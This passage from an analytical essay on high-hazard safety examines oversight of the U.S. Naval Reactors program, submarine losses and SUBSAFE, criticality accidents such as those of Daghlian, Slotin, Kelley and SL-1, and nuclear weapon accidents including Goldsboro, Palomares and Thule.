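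GAO's 1991 review was more thorough. It followed allegations about the Knolls laboratory in New York and a congressman's concern that outsiders had rarely inspected the program. GAO wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls and subcontractor employees, inviting them to talk outside working hours. It also checked dose records, took 57 air samples for asbestos, and had its own nuclear engineer study the reactor designs. It found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions and made no recommendations. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported full compliance with federal and state standards on radioactive releases.

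The auditors found that for three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a prototype site were exposed to levels above federal limits. The program's investigators blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. The auditors also found that a prototype in Idaho did not directly meet the federal criteria for siting a reactor, because a hypothetical accident would have given too high a dose at the site boundary. The NRC accepted the site because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate.

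This is good evidence because the auditors looked at raw records and talked to workers. But it covers only the laboratories and prototypes, while most of the program's reactors are in ships.

NASA began its study in 2002 to learn from the Navy's submarine programs. It called Naval Reactors a "world-class" high-reliability organization and admired its flat structure, its training and its practice of turning experience into written requirements. The evidence came largely from meetings with program officials and a training seminar, and the program's head of reactor safety confirmed that the description was accurate. The study therefore describes in detail how the system is supposed to work but provides weaker evidence of how often people follow it.

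After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, investigators examined why NASA managers had dismissed the danger from foam that struck the wing during launch, and compared the agency with organizations that had managed high risks well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) praised Naval Reactors for insisting on minority opinions and formal written recommendations. NASA had an anonymous reporting system, but its engineers found it hard to get a dissenting view to top managers.

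The board concluded that an authority independent of program managers should control technical requirements and safety decisions, and cited Naval Reactors as one example. The NASA study, however, found Naval Reactors more like the shuttle program than like the Navy's separate program to prevent flooding, because both settled most technical disputes within their own chain of command. The shuttle program also had more outside reviewers, including a safety panel that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire.

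Both descriptions are partly right. Engineers at Naval Reactors have real power over project managers, but they all answer to the same director. The comparison therefore supports giving engineers authority inside a program more than it supports any particular kind of outside oversight. The machines being compared are also very different. Naval Reactors had more than 5,000 reactor-years to learn from, while the shuttles had spent about three years in orbit.

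Praise for a program's safety can reduce scrutiny of it. When NNSA reviewed its own management for lessons from the Columbia space shuttle accident, it left out Naval Reactors because of the program's "already established and recognized strong safety program".

### Thresher, Scorpion and SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off New England in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed. Seawater would then have sprayed electrical equipment, and the reactor would have shut down. Without propulsion the submarine could not drive itself to the surface, and its system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks did not work well enough to save it.

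The sinking of the USS Thresher has been blamed partly on the rules for shutting down and restarting its reactor. After a scram, or emergency shutdown, the crew had to close the steam valves to the turbines, even though the hot reactor could still have supplied some power, and restarting it took several minutes. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustics analyst who studied recordings of the sinking, later argued that an electrical failure had stopped the reactor first and that there was no major flooding until the hull collapsed. If he is right, the loss of the reactor mattered even more.

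The rules sensibly guarded against a reactor moving back toward criticality just after a shutdown. This can happen when crews draw steam, because doing so cools the water in the reactor, and cooler water slows more neutrons. A power station can wait to restart, but a submarine near its maximum depth may need power immediately. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could keep using the remaining steam and restart sooner.

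The loss of Thresher was not a reactor accident by the program's definition, as defenders of the program's record point out. The Navy has monitored the wreck and found no sign that the fuel has released its radioactivity. But a rule that protected the reactor may have helped to sink the ship, and a count of reactor accidents does not include that kind of harm.

Two months after the loss of Thresher, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it. Each submarine had to stay within limits on depth and maneuvers until inspectors recertified it. Under SUBSAFE, a project manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from the engineers responsible for it and from a separate organization that checks compliance. The Navy has never required this much independence for its reactors, where Naval Reactors is responsible for the requirements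 and also checks compliance.

USS Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in 1968 with everyone aboard, and investigators have never established why. Theories include a torpedo accident, a battery explosion and flooding. The Navy had put off part of the work Scorpion needed under SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, and has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since that program began. Nothing found at the wreck suggests a reactor failure, but because the cause is unknown, the sinking is poor evidence for or against the safety of the Navy's reactors.

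### Cheating, contamination and self-regulation

Written exams are one of the program's main checks on its operators, and sailors have cheated on them. In 2010 the Navy found that crew members of the submarine USS Memphis had shared answers to reactor training exams, and it removed the captain. In 2014 the Navy announced that sailors at the nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had shared answers to a qualification exam for instructors.

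The Charleston case came to light because someone who was offered the answers reported it. The Navy then made the matter public and expelled many of those involved, as an organization with a good safety culture should. But the cheating had gone on for years at a site full of inspectors, and it involved people whose job was to teach the standards. Neither case led to a known reactor problem, but both show that the program's training and qualification figures can make its training look better than it is.

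The evidence on contamination is also mixed. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS Houston had been leaking slightly radioactive water, possibly for two years. The submarine had visited Japanese ports during that time. The amount of radioactivity was tiny and the Navy reported no harm, but the leak still reflects poorly on a program that prides itself on catching small faults early.

On land, the laboratories buried chemical waste in landfills for decades. Groundwater at Knolls had more iron and manganese than New York's drinking water standards allowed, although nobody drank it. Two buildings there were also contaminated with radioactive material from plutonium research for the AEC in the early 1950s, which was not part of the naval program. The Department of Energy cites surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state governments that found no discernible effect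 from nuclear-powered ships. The department has also cleared two closed naval shipyards, at Charleston and at Mare Island in California, for unrestricted use with respect to the program's radioactivity, and the EPA and the states checked the results.

Some of the program's waste appears in other records. In 1991 the program was still sending used fuel to an Idaho plant that belonged to another part of the Department of Energy. The plant dissolved the fuel to recover the uranium, a process that leaves high-level waste like Hanford's. A fair account of the deferred harm from naval propulsion would have to include that waste.

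The most serious objection is that the program largely regulates itself. Naval Reactors does not need an NRC license, and it writes the rules, inspects the work and publishes the results. The 2026 dose report and its companion, Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, both have authors from the program, and its director approved them.

Outside bodies check some of the program's work. The NRC and its advisory committee review new reactor designs, and their comments led the program to modify a prototype at least once. Environmental agencies inspect the sites on land. Auditors occasionally examine the program, as in the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016). None of these bodies supervises the ships' reactors day to day, and NASA described external review of reactor safety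 as limited to the NRC and its committee.

The program's supporters can answer that its people have strong reasons to be careful. Crews live close to the reactor and depend on it for air, water and power. A serious accident in a foreign port could close many others to American ships. The two laboratories also check each other's work, which gives the director a second technical opinion. These are stronger incentives to prevent accidents than to publish embarrassing facts, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether problems are being prevented or just not disclosed. GAO found some misclassified documents but no pattern of hiding problems, and it thought the amount of secret information had contributed to public mistrust.

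### After Rickover

Some of the program's early advantages came from Rickover himself. He won congressional support for an untried technology, recruited the first staff and stayed for more than three decades. No later director can serve that long, and none has had to choose the basic type of reactor.

Many of Rickover's methods have survived. In 2003, two decades after he left, NASA found much of the organization he had set up in the 1950s still in place, including the flat structure and the emphasis on written argument. Since 2003, the program has added more than 2,200 reactor-years without a reported accident. It has also kept its basic organization through the end of the AEC and the creation of the Department of Energy and the NNSA, probably in part because the 1982 order and the laws that followed protect the office from ordinary reorganizations.

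The order, however, preserved an office built around one person. The director still chooses the officers, reads the letters, settles dissents and approves the published record. Rickover's successors have come from inside the nuclear Navy and appear to share his standards. If a future director did not, subordinates would probably notice first, and the program's rules would require them to take their dissent to the director.

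## Criticality accidents at Los Alamos and the SL-1 reactor explosion

Naval reactor crews start and control chain reactions on purpose, while workers who purify plutonium or shape it into weapon parts have to prevent them, often with the material within arm's reach. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 such accidents through 1999, which killed 21 people. Los Alamos National Laboratory published the review, which has American and Russian authors and leaves out accidents at large power reactors.

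### Delayed and prompt criticality

Criticality safety is the practice of keeping mass, shape, reflection and moderation within limits so that no single error can start a chain reaction. A larger mass loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. A long, thin pipe leaks more neutrons than a squat tank of the same volume because it has more surface. A reflector is anything around the material that sends neutrons back into it, including metal, water and human hands. Moderation means slowing the neutrons, usually with water, which makes them more likely to cause fission. At the Soviet plant Mayak in 1953, 842 grams of plutonium went critical in 31 liters of solution, whereas the solid plutonium core that killed two people at Los Alamos weighed 6.2 kilograms and needed a reflector.

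Fission releases most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, almost instantly. Fragments of the split atoms release a small fraction of them seconds later, and these delayed neutrons determine whether people have time to react. A chain reaction is critical when *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is 1. Just above that point, the reaction still needs the delayed neutrons to grow, so power rises over seconds or minutes, and an operator or a control rod can stop it. This is called delayed criticality. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed, so at a *k* of roughly 1.0065 the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Beyond that point, called prompt criticality, power can multiply thousands of times in a small fraction of a second. Plutonium-239 has only about a third as many delayed neutrons, so a smaller increase in *k* takes it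 from delayed to prompt criticality.

A prompt burst usually ends when its own heat expands the metal or boils the water. By then everyone nearby has received a dose, so pulling the material apart only prevents more fissions.

People can survive a slower reaction only if someone notices it. At a Yugoslav institute in 1958, researchers stood near an experiment for several minutes while its power climbed, because their detectors had reached their maximum reading and stayed there. They noticed the problem only when one of them smelled ozone. Six people received between 2 and 4.3 sieverts, and one died.

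### The core that killed Daghlian and Slotin

On August 21, 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around the 6.2-kilogram core. As he moved the last brick into position, the neutron counters showed that it would make the assembly supercritical. When he pulled back his hand, the brick slipped and fell onto the center of the pile. He quickly pushed it off, but received about 5.1 sieverts and died 28 days later. An Army guard in the building received about 0.5 sieverts.

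A physicist from the Los Alamos group recalls in *Critical Assemblies* (2021) that Daghlian was breaking the rules by working alone at night. But a companion could hardly have caught the brick he dropped. The method was dangerous because anything he dropped would land on the core and bring it closer to criticality. Later machines raised part of the assembly from below so that it would fall away in an emergency.

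The laboratory had already had two accidents that year. In June, water seeped into a box of uranium cubes and made it critical. The experiment had no automatic shutdown, and the valves for filling and draining the tank were 15 feet apart. Three people received significant doses, but hand assembly continued.

On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating the technique to colleagues with the same plutonium core. He held the upper half of a beryllium shell with his thumb through a hole in the top, resting one edge on the lower half and the opposite edge on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and the shell closed. Slotin separated the halves, probably within half a second. He received about 21 sieverts and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 0.37 and 3.6 sieverts.

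Accounts differ on how far Slotin departed from normal practice. He liked to remove the spacers that kept the halves apart, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). In an eyewitness account in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, he used the screwdriver to pry the halves apart and take the spacers out. The BBC's *The Blue Flash* (2023) reports that one onlooker called his approach "improvised", but others thought it perfectly normal. If the others were right, the laboratory had come to accept a method in which one slip could kill someone.

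Senior people knew the work was dangerous. Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first reactor, warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he continued, according to APS News. According to a recollection in *Critical Assemblies*, Fermi gave him perhaps an even chance of surviving the work.

Los Alamos stopped its criticality experiments after Slotin's accident, and a memo soon afterward suggested remote controls. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) attributes the delay to the war, when assembling by hand let physicists change an experiment quickly. The war is a weaker excuse for Slotin's accident, which happened nine months after Japan surrendered.

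After the experiments resumed, operators eventually worked a quarter of a mile from the material. The laboratory had eight more accidents in experiments and research reactors through 1962, and none killed anyone. The emergency shutdown caused one of them, in 1951, by lifting a piece of uranium out of a water tank so fast that the moving water swung it toward another piece, and the two went critical. The operators saw a cloud of vapor on television and received no dose. The accident supports Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new ways to fail, but it also shows the value of distance, which protected people from an accident nobody had foreseen.

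A similar accident killed an experienced researcher at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, in 1997. He was working alone and without the required paperwork. He had miscopied the outside diameter of a copper reflector from an old logbook as 265 millimeters instead of 205, so he built the lower half of the assembly with too much copper. He then dropped a piece of the upper reflector onto the uranium. The Los Alamos National Laboratory review puts his dose at more than 4,800 rad, about ten times Daghlian's even before adjusting for the greater harm that neutrons do. The reaction continued for six and a half days, until a crew took the assembly apart by remote control.

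### Cecil Kelley's mixing tank

People at the Los Alamos recovery plant worked beside plutonium all day, so distance could not protect them. They relied on limits and procedures to keep the material from going critical.

Cecil Kelley was a chemical operator at a Los Alamos plant that extracted plutonium from residues. One of the plant's tanks normally held very dilute solutions, with less than a tenth of a gram of plutonium per liter. During an inventory at the end of 1958, workers washed plutonium-rich solids, which they should have handled separately, into another vessel. The contents of that vessel then went into the first tank, which was one meter across. About 3.1 kilograms of plutonium collected there in a layer of organic solvent floating on water. The layer was 203 millimeters thick and would have become critical at 210.

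On December 30, Kelley looked into the tank through a window and switched on the stirrer. The blades pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the solvent layer in the middle, which made the plutonium critical within about a second. Further stirring mixed the layers and stopped the reaction. Kelley's upper body received roughly 120 sieverts, plus or minus 50 percent, and he died about 36 hours later. Two other workers received 1.34 and 0.53 sieverts.

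Unlike Slotin, who knowingly took a risk, Kelley had only started a stirrer. The rule broken in Kelley's accident concerned the solids, and a narrower tank would have made that mistake far less dangerous.

The laboratory's own safety committee had reviewed the plant about a month earlier. Managers already planned to replace the large tanks with pipes six inches in diameter, which would take six to eight months. They considered the existing procedures adequate until then because those procedures had worked for more than seven years. After Kelley's death, the plant installed the new equipment within about six weeks. The earlier schedule was therefore due more to the project's low priority than to any technical obstacle. Seven years without an accident were also little evidence of what would happen if a worker put the wrong material in the tank.

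### Sixty accidents by country and cause

The review separates accidents in process plants, where a chain reaction should never occur, from those in experiments and research reactors, where one is often intended. The totals for each country come from the review's accident lists.

| Country | Process plants | Experiments and research reactors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 26 | 7 |
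| Soviet Union and Russia | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Argentina, Belgium, France and Yugoslavia | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **22** | **38** | **21** |

These counts can't be converted into accident rates because no one has published how many operations each country carried out. They also depend on what each country has disclosed. The 1989 edition listed mostly American accidents. The 19 Soviet and Russian accidents first appeared in the 2000 edition, after American and Russian scientists began working together in the 1990s.

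Five of the accidents happened in the 1940s, 22 in the 1950s and 24 in the 1960s, but only nine in the following three decades. In process plants, the rate reached about one a year in each of the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, as both countries were expanding production, and then fell to about one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the fall to narrower vessels, staff who specialized in criticality, better data and written standards. Soviet plants had used wide vessels almost everywhere to increase output, but by 1968 they had replaced more than 95 percent of them.

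Of the 22 process accidents, 21 involved solutions or slurries, in which plutonium or uranium can move, settle or become more concentrated out of sight. Each accident had more than one cause. The reviewers found that human error was the dominant cause, but that supervisors, senior managers and regulators also bore some responsibility for every one. Equipment failure played little or no part, and the reviewers attributed none of the accidents to a faulty calculation by a safety analyst.

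Such errors combined in a 1965 accident at Mayak. A supervisor sent a batch of residue to furnaces meant for material with much less uranium. An operator then telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and got the figure for batch 1826, which was about 138 times lower. Workers loaded 2.2 kilograms of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms, and the uranium went critical 11 times. Everyone left the building when the alarms sounded, and nobody received a serious dose.

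Fear of blame also contributed to at least one fatal accident, in which a supervisor had tried to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. The review recommends rules that encourage staff to report problems and place less weight on punishment, much as Naval Reactors does with its critiques.

The decline in accidents is good evidence for the high-reliability school's claim that hazardous organizations can learn. However, the plants learned largely from accidents that had already injured people. Criticality accidents are also unusually easy to learn from, because the harm is immediate and mostly limited to nearby workers. Only one of the 22 process accidents caused measurable exposure to the public.

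Plant closures after criticality accidents have also grown longer. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge reopened within three days of a 1958 accident that gave eight people significant radiation doses. According to the American Nuclear Society, accidents since the mid-1970s have tended to close plants for very long periods or permanently. The society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the most recent accident in the United States to 1978 and the most recent anywhere to 1999.

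### SL-1

The Army wanted small reactors to supply heat and electricity to remote bases, such as radar stations near the Arctic Circle. Argonne National Laboratory built a prototype in Idaho and then handed it to the Army's contractor, Combustion Engineering, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). The Army named it Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One, or SL-1. It was designed to produce 3 megawatts of heat.

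SL-1 was supposed to run for three years with little attention, so its designers loaded extra uranium into the core. They also added strips of boron, which absorbs neutrons, to limit the reaction until the extra fuel burned up. The strips bowed and apparently corroded, which made the core more reactive. In November 1960 operators replaced some of them with cadmium. By then the shutdown margin (how far below criticality the inserted control rods hold a reactor) had shrunk from 3.5–4 percent to about 3 percent, and the rods had begun to stick.

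A more basic danger was the design, which made the central control rod so powerful that raising it could start the reactor even with every other rod fully inserted. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), written for the AEC, estimates that this would happen once the rod was 16.7 inches out.

The SL-1 reactor had been shut down since December 23, 1960, for maintenance. On the evening of January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reassembling the rod drives so that the reactor could restart the next day. The job involved lifting the central rod by hand. A lift of about three inches was safe, according to Idaho National Laboratory, but at 9:01 p.m. the rod rose about 20 inches.

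At that height the reactor was about 2.4 percent above critical, more than three times the excess needed for prompt criticality. Power grew about 2.7-fold every four milliseconds and peaked near 19,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the design level. Fuel in the middle of the core vaporized and turned the surrounding water to steam. The steam drove a seven-foot column of water into the lid at about 160 feet per second. The impact threw heavy plugs out of the lid and lifted the reactor vessel about nine feet, after which the vessel dropped back into place. Two of the men died immediately, and the third died of a head injury two hours later.

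General Electric's engineers called the force of the water a "new and hitherto unexpected effect". The power surge was much less surprising. In 1954, researchers at the same Idaho site had deliberately ejected a control rod from BORAX-I, another small water-cooled reactor. They expected to melt about 4 percent of the fuel plates, but a steam explosion destroyed the reactor.

People had also caused accidents by pulling rods out by hand. The book chapter *Accidents and Destructive Tests* counts SL-1 as the third recorded case and attributes the repetition partly to the failure to write down the lesson. The Los Alamos review describes two earlier cases. In 1949 an operator at Los Alamos pulled two rods at once from a small reactor whose instruments were mostly off. In 1952 workers at Argonne, which later built SL-1, tried to replace the central rod of an experimental reactor without first draining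 the water, and four were exposed to radiation.

The boron strips and sticking rods were warnings about how the plant was being run, but the Los Alamos reviewers judge that the accident was probably independent of the core's poor condition. Still, sticking offers an innocent explanation, since a man pulling hard on a jammed rod could lift it too far when it suddenly came free.

Others have speculated that one of the men raised the rod on purpose, to kill himself or a colleague. General Electric found no chemical evidence of explosives and ruled out a hydrogen explosion. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* describes tests in which men of different strengths lifted an identical rod on a mock-up. They could raise it fast enough to cause the explosion without using all their strength. General Electric therefore concluded that manual withdrawal was the most likely cause, but noted that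 "positive proof is lacking". The rod's position and speed are equally consistent with a mistake, a jammed rod and a deliberate act, so they are not evidence of motive.

The design needed to be safe in all three cases. Reactor designers afterward adopted the "one stuck rod" rule, which SL-1 would have failed. The rule requires a reactor to stay shut down even with its most powerful control rod fully withdrawn.

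### Plutonium work at Los Alamos since 2005

The United States still makes plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos. In August 2011, technicians at PF-4, the plutonium building there, lined up eight plutonium rods inside a sealed workstation to photograph them. They ignored a posted limit, exceeding it by about 25 percent, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation based on government documents and interviews.

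A supervisor noticed the rods and told a technician to move them apart. The rules called for everyone to leave instead, because hands reflect neutrons and could have increased the risk of a chain reaction. A more senior official let other work in the room continue. Doug Bowen, the laboratory's top criticality expert, got a call about 90 minutes after the discovery, when the rods had already been moved.

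No chain reaction occurred. Safety limits are set below the amount that would go critical, so exceeding one by 25 percent does not show how close the technicians came to a chain reaction. Several people broke the rules for preventing an accident and for responding to one, which is stronger evidence against the laboratory. A Department of Energy report concluded that staff had become "de-sensitized" to the risk.

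Los Alamos had known for years that its criticality program was weak. In 2006 it had ten criticality engineers, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that advises the Department of Energy, thought it needed more than three times as many. A laboratory director replied that Los Alamos did not consider an accidental criticality "credible," although criticality accidents had killed three people there. Private companies had just taken majority control of the contract to run the laboratory, and the department was offering them bonuses for meeting production goals.

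After the 2011 incident, 12 of the 14 criticality staff left within about 18 months. Bowen blamed managers for caring more about output and avoiding bad publicity than about safety. As a former employee, he was not neutral, but a government expert group also reported in 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management".

In 2012, the laboratory found three fuel rods in another building that were missing from its tracking systems. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Excellence Unfulfilled at the LANL’s Plutonium Facility* (2013), drawing on official reports, recounts that the laboratory suspended work in two storage vaults at PF-4 that December because the safety evaluations had not properly considered how material in one place could affect material in another.

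In 2013, because of the staff shortage, federal officials and the laboratory's director halted much of the plutonium work. They expected a brief pause, but parts of PF-4 stayed closed for nearly four years. The closure stopped both pit production, which managers were trying to protect, and the testing of old pits. An internal estimate put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day.

Los Alamos recovered slowly. In early 2017, it was the only one of 24 department sites to fail its annual criticality review. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the lab had 10 fully qualified criticality engineers and, by the safety board's calculation, needed 27. The NNSA had threatened a fine of more than half a million dollars in 2015 but never imposed it.

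Pressure to make pits has since grown, and outsiders have less information about the work. An NNSA team set up in August 2025 to improve production is examining criticality analyses and controls and looking for safety requirements to reduce. Some of these requirements may well be unnecessary. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote that the NNSA had not given it the team's draft action plan, and that it had not received a completed department study of pit production or the annual criticality report due that January. It also wrote that the department often struggles to keep enough criticality experts.

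## Accidents with nuclear weapons

Engineers judge a nuclear weapon by two demands, which they call "always/never". It must always explode when the President orders its use and must never explode because of an accident, a fault or an unauthorized act. The demands conflict because anything that blocks an accidental explosion might also block or delay an intended one. As Schlosser told Drollette, a bomb whose nuclear core is stored separately cannot cause a nuclear explosion by accident, but its crew would need time to install the core before an attack.

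The military had practical reasons to distrust safety devices. In the mid-1960s a safety mechanism in a submarine missile warhead worked so badly that the Navy had almost no confidence in the warhead and eventually had to replace every one. Early electronic locks, which kept a weapon unusable until someone entered a code, had batteries that could run down without warning and leave the weapon locked.

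### From removable cores to sealed pits

In most designs, high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. Detonators set off the explosive at many points at once, and the inward blast squeezes the core enough to start a runaway chain reaction. Until the late 1950s, American crews carried the core separately and inserted it only when they might need the bomb.

In August 1950, a B-29 carrying a nuclear bomb crashed and burned at a California air base, and the bomb's conventional explosive went off while crews were fighting the fire. The crash and explosion killed 19 people, according to Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows*. A nuclear explosion was impossible because the plane carried no nuclear core.

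In the late 1950s the weapons laboratories began to seal the core, or pit, inside the bomb. This suited the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and wanted some bombers armed and ready at all times. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a crash could still scatter plutonium. A 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

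The laboratories' main protection against a crash or fire, which would probably set off the explosive at one point instead of at every detonator together, was one-point safety. A weapon is one-point safe if an explosion starting at any single point produces no nuclear yield. The lopsided blast breaks up the core without squeezing it enough for a nuclear explosion. One-point safety offers no protection if the bomb's electrical system fires all the detonators as designed.

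### Goldsboro, switch by switch

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert (a program that kept armed bombers in the air around the clock) lost its right wing and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight men aboard died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons (equivalent to four million tons of TNT), fell out.

Sandia's investigators called the bombs Weapon 1 and Weapon 2. Weapon 1 came down by parachute and landed almost intact. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a reconstruction of the bomb's fall by R. N. Brodie, who wrote a history of weapon safety for Sandia in 1987.

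| Step | In an attack | Weapon 1 at Goldsboro |
|---|---|---|
| Pins come out of the bomb's generator | A crew member pulls a lanyard | The twisting bomb bay pulled a pin out |
| Ready/safe switch turns to "arm" | A crew member sends a 28-volt signal from the cockpit | The switch stayed at "safe" |
| Generator supplies power | The falling bomb pulls out a cable | Happened |
| Pressure switches close, parachute opens, timer runs, batteries start | The bomb descends | Happened |
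| Crush switch sends the firing signal | The bomb hits the ground | Happened, but the ready/safe switch prevented a nuclear explosion |

Only the pins and the ready/safe switch required a decision by the crew, and the breakup of the aircraft pulled out the pins. The later devices detected that the bomb was falling, so they provided little protection once it had dropped from the aircraft with its generator working.

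In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". He counted four safety mechanisms, as Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported when the memo became public. One was not effective in the air, and the breakup had defeated two others, leaving what Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* instead reports that five of six safety devices failed, so the count depends on what is considered a device.

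Some readers of the memo doubted that the bomb had come close to a nuclear explosion, because that requires all the explosive to go off at the same moment. Wellerstein calls this objection irrelevant because the bomb was going through the normal sequence for firing all its detonators together.

A better objection is that the switch was at "safe" and worked. In an internal film, Sandia engineers accept that some people could say the bomb performed exactly as designed, but they also mention thirty-odd other incidents in which a ready/safe switch operated by accident.

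Weapon 2's parachute did not open, and the impact turned the indicator on its switch to "arm". But the impact also damaged the switch contacts, and the high-voltage battery had never started, so the bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive at first said Weapon 2 had come closer to detonating than the other bomb, then corrected itself after hearing from Schlosser.

How close Weapon 1 came to a nuclear explosion depends on how likely a disintegrating aircraft was to jolt the switch or send it 28 volts, a common voltage in aircraft wiring. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was referring to this kind of failure in 1963 when he told colleagues that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented one. The thirty-odd earlier malfunctions are good evidence that the last safeguard was weak, but nobody can calculate a probability of failure from them without knowing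 how many switches were in service and for how long.

Safety and readiness did not conflict in the case of the lanyards. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, had complained about them in February 1959 because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations. The Air Force had begun a program to remove them by the time of the crash, but these bombs still had theirs.

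### Palomares and Thule

Airborne alert continued for seven years after Goldsboro. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with a refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the 11 people aboard the two planes. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. One-point safety prevented a nuclear yield, but the explosions scattered plutonium around the village. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation and took until April to recover one bomb from the sea. Spain wanted the nuclear side of the accident kept quiet, so Air Force press officers called the missing weapon "the thing that is not a bomb" when they told reporters that they had still not found it.

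The Air Force cut back the flights but did not end them. On January 21, 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, killing one of its seven crew members. Fire and explosions destroyed all four of its hydrogen bombs. Workers spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

The Air Force kept the Thule bomber, a B-52, over the base's radar station partly as a safety measure. The station watched for Soviet missiles, and if it went silent, the crew could tell headquarters what had happened. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the station and the bomber, and headquarters might have taken their silence as a sign of a Soviet attack. Sagan warned about this kind of accident, in which a safeguard creates a new danger. The Air Force ended airborne alert the day after the crash.

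### Thirty-two accidents or more than a thousand weapons

The Defense Department's list of 32 Broken Arrows, or nuclear weapons accidents, covers 1950 to 1980. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, reports that the department prepared the list after a missile exploded in Arkansas in 1980. Schlosser's book *Command and Control* gives a much larger figure from Sandia, more than 1,000 weapons involved in accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968.

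Much of the gap comes from definitions. The Pentagon counts events and Sandia counted weapons, so the Thule crash adds one to the Pentagon's total and four to Sandia's. Sandia also included incidents, which can be as minor as a handling mistake. The Pentagon's definition of a Broken Arrow covers an unauthorized launch or release, a fire, an explosion, a release of radioactivity and a nuclear detonation. It includes dropping a bomb with no core into the sea, but not a lightning strike on an armed missile. Schlosser considers the lightning strike more dangerous. He found that 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have led to a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no core.

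Secrecy also accounts for some of the gap. In January 1961 an American F-100 fighter at Lakenheath, England, dropped its fuel tanks by mistake as the pilot started the engine. The fuel caught fire and flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the plane, but firefighters put them out before the bomb's explosive went off. The American and British governments denied the accident, and it is not on the official list. Arms Control Wonk's *Broken Arrows* (2011) also notes the omission, though it describes the accident as a crash on takeoff. All these figures are for American weapons, and other nuclear states have published much less.

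Neither total is a good measure of how often a bomb came close to a nuclear explosion. A count of complete weapons that went through a fire, a violent impact or an electrical fault would be more useful. Schlosser reports that by the late 1960s fires had reached 23 weapons without detonating them. By the same reasoning as for the Navy's reactors, that record cannot rule out a risk of detonation as high as 12 percent each time fire reaches a weapon.

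### The 1968 standards

Until 1968, the usual requirement was that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion should not exceed one in a million, but nobody had specified what that figure applied to. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes the concern of Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be about one in 100, which Walske thought no responsible official could accept.

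In a letter of March 14, 1968, he set separate limits for normal conditions and accidents. In normal storage and operation, the risk from faulty components was not to exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. For 10,000 warheads, the combined limit was one in 100,000. In abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, the limit was one in a million for each warhead exposed. After launch but before the final arming signal, the limit was one in 10,000.

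It would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion to show that weapons met the limit on the probability of a nuclear explosion in an accident. Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear weapon safety department, instead wanted parts that would behave predictably in any accident.

Stan Spray led a group that burned, crushed and baked weapon components to see how they failed. They found that heat could turn a fiberglass circuit board from an insulator into a conductor, and that solder could melt, flow and reconnect a broken circuit. A fire could therefore create electrical paths that were not in the weapon's design.

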